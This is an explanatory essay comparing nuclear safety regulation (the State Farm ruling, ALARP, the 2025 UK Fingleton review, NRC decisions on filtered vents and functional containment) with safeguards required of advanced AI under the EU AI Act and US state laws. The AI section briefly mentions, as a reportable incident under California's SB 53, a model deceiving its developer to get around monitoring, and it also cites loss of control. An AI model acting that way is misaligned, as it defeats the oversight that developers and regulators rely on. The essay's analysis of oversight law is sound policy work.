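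In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily in cancelling the requirement. All nine justices agreed that if detachable automatic belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring airbags. A majority also found that it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone deliberately disconnects it, whereas an ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip. The Court accepted that agencies often have to decide under uncertainty, but it required this one to explain why the uncertainty favoured cancellation.

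The department restored a version of the requirement in 1984. Under *State Farm*, an agency can still remove a barrier when it has good evidence that the barrier is useless. But *State Farm* and *Benzene* together tend to favour existing rules, because an agency needs reasons both to add a rule and to remove one. This helps to preserve containment buildings, which regulators have required for decades, but it favours having no barriers for a new technology that has no safety rules.

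### ALARP and gross disproportion

British law puts more of the burden on the owner. *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway gave way. The law required the board to make its roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The board lost because it hadn't shown this.

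The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 extended a similar duty to employers in general, and it requires the accused to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. Engineers and regulators call the duty ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, later divided risks into three bands. The owner of a plant in the highest band must normally reduce the risk or stop operating. In the middle band, the public tolerates the risk as long as it is ALARP. In the lowest band, called "broadly acceptable", the duty still applies but regulators don't press for further improvements.

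Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, reports that in practice the nuclear industry treats a cost as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds the benefit by a factor of 10 at the top of the middle band and a factor of 1 at the bottom. Suppose the barrier worth $4.2 million over twenty years costs $20 million. The NRC can't justify it as a backfit beyond adequate protection, but a British owner near the top of the band would have to install it, since the owner could refuse only if it cost more than about $42 million. Near the bottom of the band, the owner could refuse if it cost more than about $4.2 million, the same threshold as in the United States.

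The best argument for a large factor is that risk estimates for rare accidents can easily be ten times too low. If this one is, the barrier is worth $42 million, more than the $20 million the owner spends on it. But a factor of 10 is hard to justify where people know the risk well, as they do with falls. An owner who spends ten times what a precaution against falls is worth could probably prevent more injuries by spending the same money elsewhere.

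The factor's legal basis is also uncertain. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered the case of knitting workers whose hearing had been damaged by factory noise. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the judgment as calling gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires only what is reasonably practicable. According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding.

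### The 2025 UK review

John Fingleton, an economist, led a taskforce that the British government set up to find out why nuclear projects had become so slow and expensive. He called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build them and made 47 recommendations. He criticised regulators for excessive caution but also blamed owners, who often add a safeguard because they expect this to be less trouble than arguing about it.

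One of his examples is a set of filters that designers added to the ventilation of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor during its British safety review. He says the filters cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the reduction is 0.0001 millisieverts a year. Under the standard assumption that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of a fatal cancer, the filters reduce the yearly risk to the most exposed people by about 1 in 200 million.

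During the same review, some inspectors objected to the height of the reactor's fuel pool. They cited a rule from Sizewell B, a plant with a very different design, that limited lifts to 30 centimetres. One proposed alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, so the dispute wasted time and money without producing a barrier.

Fingleton's most general complaint concerns the targets set by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. For routine operation, it treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. At 5% per sievert, the corresponding dose is

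0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08, so one flight delivers four years' worth of the target dose. The target marks the level below which inspectors needn't spend more time on a safety case. It isn't a legal limit, but Fingleton argues that inspectors and owners treat it as something a plant has to achieve.

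He recommended that the government define which risks are broadly acceptable, and that regulators normally treat anything below that level as ALARP. He also wanted legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. This test would be based on the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. He wanted owners to calculate costs and benefits more often, because most defend their ALARP decisions with qualitative arguments.

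Some of the evidence for reform comes from people who work in safety. *A new path for nuclear?*, Liversedge's feature for the British Safety Council, describes how builders at Hinkley Point C grind concrete to a very smooth finish even in underground areas where it has little use. Kelvin Williams, an occupational hygienist there, says the work exposes people to silica dust, noise and vibration. A precaution against one risk creates others, as Sunstein warned. In 2025 ONR acknowledged that it knew of cases in which industry or regulators had interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes, but it pointed out that 75% of respondents to its 2024 survey considered its enforcement proportionate to the breaches involved.

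Fingleton makes a good case that the industry overspends on reducing small routine doses. Engineers can measure these doses, and even the cautious 5% assumption gives a tiny risk. The evidence of overspending is much weaker for barriers against catastrophes, where the main uncertainty is how often accidents happen. The reactor filters fall between these two cases. Fingleton judges them by comparing emissions with a dose limit for normal operation, but the Windscale filters proved worth their cost in a fire. A complete case against the new filters would also need an estimate of what they would catch in an accident. Fingleton accepts that some of ONR's targets reflect the potential for large-scale harm, and he asks for a review of all the targets rather than a general relaxation.

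### The government's response and the critics

The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, but Minhinick notes in a legal commentary, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), that the government planned to carry out some of them differently. The government's response, also titled *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) and published in March, promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation instead of abolishing the test. The response reverses the test by describing the benefit as grossly disproportionate to the cost, which suggests that a definition might be useful. The government also promised a panel of experts to clarify which risks are broadly acceptable. It did not change the legal dose limits or the 5% assumption. In the United States, the NRC has proposed removing a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules while keeping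 its dose limits, according to Federal News Network's *NRC seeks 'clarity' in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026).

Another British change would let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. This could affect the burden of proof as much as a new definition would. An owner who now has to show that a barrier costs too much could also argue that it would delay a power station the country needs.

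*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, agrees that the present system is complicated and uncertain. But it warns that if the government treats caution as inefficiency, it changes the baseline for deciding what is proportionate. It also warns that ministers may weaken a regulator's independence by telling it to support national goals. The warning about the baseline is important for rare accidents, because years without a major accident may make existing barriers look excessive, although some of them may have helped prevent one.

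In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the government has relied on assumption instead of evidence, played down safety risks and failed to compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The comparison matters because delay does less harm if the country can get its electricity another way. Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so his review couldn't settle how nuclear power compares with the alternatives.

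Fingleton also criticised the £700 million that Hinkley Point C has spent on protecting fish, which the owner's modelling suggests will save about one salmon every twelve years and up to about 550 other fish a year. Environmental groups objected to the review on different grounds. Hampshire & Isle of Wight Wildlife Trust's *From false choices to real risk* complains that the review wrongly blamed nature protection for delays and had no environmental specialist on its panel. The fish rules aren't nuclear safety barriers, so even if the trust is right, its complaint doesn't affect the calculation about small radiation doses.

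Kevin Bampton, who heads the British Occupational Hygiene Society, told Liversedge that ONR's occupational health team is tiny and tends to respond strictly to problems because it has no time to discuss them. If he is right, a new legal test will achieve little without more inspectors, because weighing a barrier's costs and benefits takes more work than requiring it.

The reforms were running late by the autumn of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that some of the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days overdue. ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers how they planned to speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*,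 2026). ONR had also consulted on new principles for assessing safety cases, and the final version was expected in December 2026 (Nuclear Industry Association, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, 2026).

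## Where risk calculations and engineering rules disagree: filtered vents and containment for new reactors

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC's staff recommended filtered containment vents even though their own cost-benefit calculation did not justify them. A filtered vent is a pipe that releases gas from a containment before the pressure can break it, with a filter that traps most of the radioactive particles. Sweden has required filtered vents since the 1980s. The NRC considered them for almost three years and decided not to require them.

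### Why a small containment needs a vent

The American dispute concerned 31 boiling-water reactors, 23 with the Mark I containment and eight with the similar Mark II (Wright, 2013, *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*). A Mark I is about an eighth the size of the containment around a pressurised-water reactor, according to a report cited in Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013). At the same temperature, a given amount of hydrogen therefore adds about eight times as much pressure. Boiling-water reactors also contain about three times as much zirconium, the source of the hydrogen.

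The Mark I containment can be so small because it condenses steam. The reactor vessel stands in a steel chamber called the drywell, and pipes lead from there to the wetwell, a chamber half full of water. If steam escapes from the reactor, it bubbles through the water and turns back into liquid. But hydrogen doesn't condense, and after many hours without cooling the water becomes too hot to condense much steam.

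Slides by the NRC staff describe a simulated blackout in which a pump driven by the reactor's own steam cooled the core for about 18 hours. Five hours after the pump stopped, the core was uncovered, and three hours after that it collapsed into the bottom of the vessel. By then, gas was leaking past the lid of the drywell. The molten core broke through the vessel about eleven hours later.

A vent relieves the pressure, but only water on the drywell floor can stop molten fuel from spreading across it and melting through the steel wall. The staff simulated the accident with and without each measure and calculated how much of the core's caesium escaped within 48 hours. Caesium-137, which stays in soil for decades, causes most of the long-term dose.

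| Measures taken after the steam-driven pump stops | Share of the core's caesium released |
|---|---|
| None | 1.32% |
| Vent from the wetwell | 0.46% |
| Spray water into the core | 0.38% |
| Both | 0.34% |

When operators both add water and vent the containment, it stays intact and the gas passes through the wetwell's water, which removes much of the caesium. Some still escapes because venting deliberately opens the last barrier. The added water can also rise until it blocks the wetwell vent, and operators must then vent from the drywell, which releases gas that hasn't passed through the wetwell's water. In either case, a filter on the vent pipe would catch much of the caesium left in the gas.

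### Sweden's release target

Sweden required filters without having had a severe accident of its own. After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government made a filter a condition for the continued operation of Barsebäck, a plant with two boiling-water reactors about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. The filter, which began service in 1985, was a concrete tower containing about 10,000 cubic metres of gravel, on which steam would condense and particles would settle. In February 1986, two months before Chernobyl, the government required the country's other ten reactors to limit releases too. Most of them use a more compact filter that bubbles the gas through water.

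The government's two aims were that nobody should die of acute radiation sickness after a severe accident and that no large area of land should become unusable for a long time. For the second aim, it set a limit on releases of 0.1% of the caesium in a core of 1,800 megawatts thermal, the size of a Barsebäck reactor. The limit is a fixed amount of caesium, so a 3,000-megawatt reactor may release only 0.06% of its own. In the American simulation with both water and a vent, the release was more than three times even the higher figure of 0.1%.

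The Swedish target assumes a meltdown and limits what may escape, so nobody had to show that a meltdown was likely enough to justify the expense. The approach still used probability to decide which accidents to consider, since it let designers ignore extremely unlikely events such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel. But it did not discount the remaining accidents for being rare.

### From the 1989 letter to the 2012 staff paper

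The NRC's own programme on Mark I containments began with a staff plan in December 1987, according to the agency's *Issue 157*. The staff wanted stronger vents, better means of lowering the reactor's pressure, an alternative water supply, and improved procedures and training. The commissioners approved only the vents and left the other proposals to a study of each plant. In 1989 the NRC wrote to owners, urging them to install "hardened" vents, with pipes strong enough to carry high-pressure gas out of the building without bursting.

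The staff did not recommend the same for every Mark II plant. In that design, molten fuel can break the pipes that lead to the wetwell, so gas may reach the vent without passing through water. The staff concluded that venting would then have unacceptable consequences off site unless the plant also had an external filter like Sweden's. So by the end of the 1980s they already thought that an unfiltered vent could do more harm than good, but they recommended neither vents nor filters for Mark II plants as a group.

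The NRC's 2012 order for reliable vents was meant to help operators prevent a meltdown. It left open what would happen if they had to vent after one. The NRC's *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems* (2012), a staff paper better known as SECY-12-0157, gave the commissioners four options:

1. Keep the vents already ordered.
2. Make the vents strong enough to work after the core has melted.
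3. Add a filter to the stronger vents.
4. Set a standard for how much radioactive material a plant must retain, and let each owner choose how to meet it.

The staff calculated the costs and benefits of the second and third options per reactor, first with a core damage frequency of one in 50,000 years and then with one ten times higher:

| | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
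| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit at 1 in 50,000 years | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Benefit minus cost | −$1.1 million | −$14.5 million |
| Benefit at 1 in 5,000 years | $9.4 million | $16.5 million |
| Benefit minus cost | +$7.4 million | +$0.4 million |

At the higher frequency, the filtered vent's benefit seems to exceed its cost, but most of that benefit comes from the vent rather than the filter. The filter adds $14.1 million to the cost and only $7.1 million to the benefit. On these figures, the filter is worth adding only if core damage occurs at each reactor more often than about once in 2,500 years.

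The break-even rate is far above what American risk assessments predict, but close to the actual rate of meltdowns worldwide. By 2012 power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and five large cores had melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. This is a poor estimate for an American plant, because it mixes very different designs and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. Still, it shows that the break-even rate is not absurd.

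The result also depends on how much harm a filter would prevent. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, which accompanied the staff paper, assumed that the reactors had an average of 25 years left to run. At one accident in 50,000 years, a given reactor has a 1-in-2,000 chance of ever needing its filter. To be worth $14.1 million, the filter must save about $28 billion when needed, before discounting. The staff's figures imply a saving of only $1.4 billion. The estimated cost of Fukushima was well over $100 billion for three reactors, so a supporter of filters could reasonably question the staff's estimate of the harm as well as the frequency.

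### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff chose the third option. They acknowledged that the quantified costs exceeded the benefits, but argued that the calculation left out too much. Their main reason was defence in depth. A Mark I containment is quite likely to fail once the core melts, and venting deliberately opens the last barrier. A filter partly replaces that barrier, and it traps particles regardless of how well the operators have handled the rest of the accident.

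They also cited uncertainty about how often accidents happen, how they develop, and what they cost. Another reason was that operators who expect a "clean" release may vent earlier, which keeps the pressure down and reduces how much hydrogen leaks into the surrounding building. Hydrogen leaked into the reactor buildings this way at Fukushima.

These arguments are of different kinds. Analysts had failed to quantify the benefit of earlier venting, but a better model could include it. Defence in depth, at least on the structuralist view, is a reason to have a barrier whatever the model shows. The staff combined the two as "qualitative factors", which made it hard to tell how much the calculation would have to improve before the staff changed their minds.

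Foreign practice supported filtered vents. Of 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, 13 already had them and the owners of 25 more had committed to install them. Only four had neither a filter nor any plan for one.

### The industry's alternative

The commissioners heard from both sides in January 2013. In the NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013), Maria Korsnick, chief nuclear officer of a company that owned some of the reactors, said the industry had stopped asking whether a filter was worth having and instead asked how best to prevent contamination of the land. Its answer was to cool the molten core with water. She argued that without cooling, the core would melt through the containment wall and gas would escape through the hole, so a filter on the vent pipe would do nothing. The cooling water, she said, would also trap much of the radioactive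 material inside the building.

Korsnick also rejected opening a filtered vent and leaving it open. As the steam condensed, the pressure inside would fall below atmospheric pressure and draw in air, which could form an explosive mixture with the hydrogen. She preferred to open and close the vent repeatedly, six to eight times in the first day, and to keep the gas inside as long as possible so particles could settle. She asked for the fourth option, under which an owner could still choose a filter if an analysis of the plant supported it.

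The NRC's simulations supported her view that water was essential, but they did not show that it was enough, because some caesium still escaped with both water and a vent. Her plan also depends on people or automatic controls operating a valve correctly many times during a meltdown, whereas the staff wanted a filter partly because it would help even if the response went badly. Preston Swafford of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs three Mark I reactors at Browns Ferry, supported the industry's position but told the commissioners that he had reserved space for a filter building in case filters proved worthwhile.

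### The 2013 vote

On 19 March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents and told the staff to spend a year preparing the basis for a rule on filtering. According to the NRC news release, the staff had to consider both a filter on the vent and the industry's approach. The release gave no vote count, and outside accounts appear to disagree. National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* (2013) reported a 3–2 vote to defer the decision. Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, reported a 4–1 vote against ordering filters in *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*.

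Both counts fit the positions that Beyond Nuclear describes. Allison Macfarlane, the chairman, wanted to order filters at once. George Apostolakis, William Magwood and William Ostendorff preferred slower rulemaking, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the order for filters. Three of the five favoured deferral, and four rejected an immediate order. *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents* (Wald, 2013) reported that Macfarlane had been influenced by a visit to Fukushima, where she travelled through deserted villages and past fallow fields.

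The NRC's order *All Operating Boiling-Water Reactor Licensees With Mark I And Mark II Containments* (2013), issued in June, gave two legal grounds. A vent that helps prevent a meltdown was necessary for adequate protection, so the NRC did not have to consider its cost. Making the vent work after a meltdown was a "cost-justified substantial safety improvement", although the staff's main estimate put its cost at more than twice its benefit. The NRC justified this second requirement by citing defence in depth and the other qualitative factors. It accepted these as grounds for overriding a shortfall in benefits of about $1 million per reactor, but not yet one of more than $14 million.

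### How the NRC closed the question

The staff reversed their recommendation two years later. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, gave the commissioners three reasons. First, a more detailed risk assessment estimated a lower frequency of core damage from long blackouts than the 2012 paper had. Second, the staff had more confidence in the new figures, so the remaining uncertainty mattered less. Third, external water supplies, which owners already planned to add to comply with the 2013 order, would prevent the core from melting through the wall in a wide range of accidents.

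The staff then compared the risk with the NRC's safety goals. They found no risk of prompt death in any accident they analysed. The individual risk of a fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the goal, even without a filter, and it stayed below the goal when they assumed nobody evacuated and people sheltered at home. Since the plants already met the goals, a filter could not count as a substantial improvement in safety, and its cost would again far exceed its calculated benefit.

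Filters did better on measures that the goals leave out, reducing both the area of land that people would have to leave and the number of people affected by long-term restrictions. Sweden had set out to prevent this harm, but preventing it could not change the outcome of a test based on each person's risk of dying. The analysis also excluded sabotage and terrorism.

Satorius still planned a rule on vents and water, though without filters. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the rule altogether, with Jeff Baran dissenting. NEI, the industry's trade association, argued in *NRC Vote Eliminates Need for External Containment Filters* (2015) that adding water gave the better protection. In a press release reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Markey* (2015), Senator Edward Markey complained that the NRC would not even ask the public for comments. The 2013 order remained in force,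 so the plants kept their stronger vents.

New evidence explains part of this history. Water prevents a failure that a filter can't, and the 2012 paper had used a generic estimate of core damage frequency instead of modelling the accidents one by one. But filters had also failed the cost-benefit test in 2012, and the biggest change was in how much weight the staff gave to uncertainty. In 2012 they saw their doubts about the model as a reason to add a barrier, while in 2015 they worried less because they had a more detailed model. The 2015 reasoning is only partly convincing, because a more detailed model can still be incomplete.

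Sweden and the United States disagreed mainly about how to decide whether to require filters. Satorius observed that in most countries with filters, it seemed enough to conclude that they would help in a severe accident. American analysts multiplied that benefit by the very small probability of such an accident. More simulations of a Mark I containment could not have settled whether the decision should depend on that probability.

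### Containment without a containment building

A second dispute concerns reactors that nobody has built yet. Developers of several new designs want to use functional containment in place of the leaktight building that the 1971 rule requires. The regulator then judges all the barriers together by how much radioactive material gets past them. In its simplest form, the calculation is

release = inventory × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

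where each f is the share of the material reaching a barrier that gets through it. Suppose that the fuel lets out 1 part in 10,000, the reactor's cooling circuit lets out a tenth of that, and an ordinary building lets out half of what remains. The plant releases 1 part in 200,000. A plant with weaker fuel and a very tight building could release the same amount, and a regulator who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either.

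The best-known example uses coated fuel particles. Each particle is a grain of uranium fuel smaller than a millimetre across, surrounded by layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the fission products. The Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor designed by the American company X-energy, would hold about 220,000 fuel balls with some 18,000 particles in each, or about four billion particles, each with its own containment. If one particle in 100,000 has a faulty coating, the fuel releases at most about 0.001% of its fission products, which is far below Sweden's percentage even without counting any other barrier.

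The four billion fuel particles are not independent barriers, because a single cause can damage many of them. Random faults barely matter, since each particle holds so little radioactive material, but a fault in the coating furnace could weaken a whole batch, and an accident that overheats the core stresses every particle at once. To limit overheating, designers use a core that produces little heat for its size and loses it through the vessel wall, which should keep the fuel below about 1,600°C without pumps. Idaho National Laboratory has heated irradiated particles to between 1,600°C and 1,800°C for hundreds of hours, and very few failed. This is much better evidence than the AEC had for its emergency cooling in 1970, but it applies only if manufacturers make the fuel as well as the laboratory's suppliers did.

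There is also a physical argument against a leaktight building. In a water-cooled reactor, the building has to hold in steam that would otherwise carry fission products away. In a gas-cooled reactor with a broken pipe, the helium escapes within minutes or hours and carries little radioactivity, while the fuel takes days to reach its highest temperature. A tight building would trap the helium, and the pressure could then push out whatever the hot fuel released later. Some designers therefore prefer a building that lets the first gas out and then closes, but air may get in and react with the hot graphite in the core.

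The NRC has been moving towards this approach for decades. In 1988 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed an early gas-cooled design without a conventional containment and reported that nobody had been able to describe a reasonably credible accident in which the public would need one. In 1993 the commissioners agreed to judge advanced designs by how well their containment performs, and in 2018 they approved a method for setting the performance criteria. The method sorts accidents by frequency and sets lower dose limits for the more frequent ones.

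Critics reply that a building also protects against accidents that nobody has described. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, made this kind of objection to the plant that TerraPower plans at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor does not use coated particles, and its functional containment relies partly on the liquid sodium coolant, which is under little pressure and absorbs much of the caesium and iodine. The NRC's staff finished their safety review for the construction permit in December 2025 but postponed their final judgment on the functional containment because the design was still preliminary. Lyman pointed out that if the staff later found it inadequate, adding a containment building to a plant already under construction would be wholly impractical.

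His point about timing is the strongest part of the case. Swafford could reserve land for a filter and decide later whether to build it, but a company can't put off that decision for a building that has to enclose the reactor. A regulator who waits for better evidence may therefore lose the chance to act on it.

### Part 53

The NRC wrote the functional approach into Part 53, a set of licensing rules that covers all types of reactor and took effect in April 2026. Applicants may still use the older rules. Part 53 requires applicants to keep doses from design-basis accidents within set limits, but it doesn't require a containment building. Applicants must also provide enough defence in depth to compensate for uncertainties in their analysis, and they may not rely on any single design feature or human action, however robust, to keep the plant safe.

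This combines the two views of defence in depth. The amount of protection depends on how uncertain the analysis is, as rationalists want, but the ban on relying on a single feature applies whatever the analysis shows, as structuralists want. A plant that relied on excellent fuel alone would fail, while one that also had a sound cooling circuit and an ordinary building could pass.

Applicants must also assess the plant's overall risk, but they propose the risk measure and the target, and the NRC decides whether to accept both. An earlier draft of the rule used the agency's safety goals as limits, but the commissioners removed them in 2024. Supporters of the change argue that core damage frequency means little for a reactor whose fuel can't melt in the usual way, and that the safety goals were never meant to be limits for individual plants.

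The choice of risk measure can decide the result, as it did for filtered vents. A limit on the frequency of large releases would take account of contaminated land, which a target for each neighbour's risk of death would leave out. The arrangement resembles the one at Dresden in 1957, where the utility chose the accident that its containment had to survive, but the NRC now has far more experience to draw on in challenging the choice.

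### The executive order

In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue the final versions within eighteen months, by late November 2026. He also asked the agency to set strict limits on when it may demand changes to a reactor's design after construction has begun, and to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which the NRC has since proposed to drop.

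According to the order, the NRC has tried to protect Americans from very remote risks without considering how this caution harms the country's energy supply and security. There is also a good technical argument that requiring the same containment building for a 10-megawatt reactor as for one 300 times larger ignores the difference in hazard. Sweden's target limits releases to a fixed amount of caesium, and a 10-megawatt reactor contains so little that it could release about 18% of its caesium and still meet the target.

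Opponents object that the order directs the NRC to remove margins on a political deadline, before most of the new designs have any operating record. The limit on late design changes is a particular problem for functional containment. If the NRC issues construction permits before judging whether the barriers are good enough, it needs to be free to demand changes later. With less of that freedom, it should ask for more evidence before construction starts.

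The case for omitting the containment building from reactors with coated fuel rests largely on evidence that the fuel particles have survived temperatures that would destroy ordinary fuel. For Kemmerer, the evidence on the complete set of barriers was still incomplete when the staff finished their review, so they relied on a rule about uncertainty. The older rule required a containment building until someone showed that the plant could do without it, while the newer one lets construction begin on a preliminary analysis but requires proof before the plant may operate.

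## Safeguards that laws require of advanced AI, and the grounds given for them

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to build a specific safety barrier, the way American rules have required containment buildings since 1971. The laws mostly require developers to write safety plans, follow them and report accidents. The clearest duties to build safeguards into AI systems are in European law, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

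Legislators often call the most capable models "frontier models" and usually identify them by how much computation was used to train them. The table separates duties to build something from duties to plan, report or undergo an audit.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Duty to build a safeguard | Duty to plan, report or undergo an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk uses: people must be able to stop the system | Under other articles |
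| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025 | In part: developers must reduce serious risks and protect models from theft, by means they choose | Test models and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Applies since 1 January 2026 | No | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | No | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | No | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
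| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | A promise of internal controls | A promise of outside audits |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Would have required the ability to shut models down | Would have required a safety plan and audits |

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024, an archived copy of the law). The Act's engineering duties apply to systems with high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or controlling critical infrastructure.

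Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Under *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The duty applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Its stated aim, which follows the same reasoning as defence in depth, is to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

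A stop button is an active barrier that works only if somebody notices the problem and presses it in time. Article 14 therefore also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For systems that recognise people from a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This redundancy has the weakness Sagan described, because each checker may rely on the other.

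Compliance is hard to test for the same reason. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists without learning whether a tired operator would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may pass oversight that doesn't work, with experiments on real overseers, which take more resources and give results that depend on the setting.

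Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require them to use it. The article also has no equivalent of the FAA's rule, which treats multiple failures as a single failure until the manufacturer shows they are independent. A second copy of the same model could therefore count as a backup, although it would probably make the same mistakes.

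Both articles were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026) and to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were slow to start work. The EU had written the duty before anyone had settled how to check compliance, a common difficulty with performance-based rules.

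Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Omnibus left the August 2025 starting date in place. The preamble justifies these duties by citing harms that such models could foreseeably cause, including major accidents, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control. Like WASH-740, it gives no probabilities for these harms.

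In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test each model against that level, and add safeguards or hold the model back if it falls short. The code suggests safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and monitoring what users ask for, but lets the company choose. It is more specific about preventing theft of models, and lists security measures that a company may replace only with equally protective ones.

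A program that sorts job applications will need a stop control, but no article names one for the powerful model it may run on. There is a case for this difference. A program with one job is obviously safe when switched off, and the employer can read the applications instead. For a general-purpose model with millions of users, a regulator knows less about which safeguard would work best. But as a result, the companies with the most dangerous models have the most freedom to choose their own safeguards.

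### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year. The legislature found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control unless companies develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The legislature also found that the big developers already published safety plans, but that some reported too little and too inconsistently to protect the public. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office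 of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while innovation continues.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A safeguard that a company promises in its plan becomes a legal duty, but the company can drop the promise if it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days. The State Farm decision also requires a regulator to give reasons for removing a safety requirement, and a court can reject those reasons. SB 53, by contrast, sets no standard that the company's justification must meet.

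California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California will therefore collect a narrower record than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety equipment whether or not anyone is hurt.

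New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back some of what she had removed before she signed the bill in December. The final text, settled in March 2026, largely follows California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its purpose as shaping developers' safety protocols through transparency and safety requirements. Hochul justified the law by saying that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from the harms of AI. She also agreed to create a state office to receive incident reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency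 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

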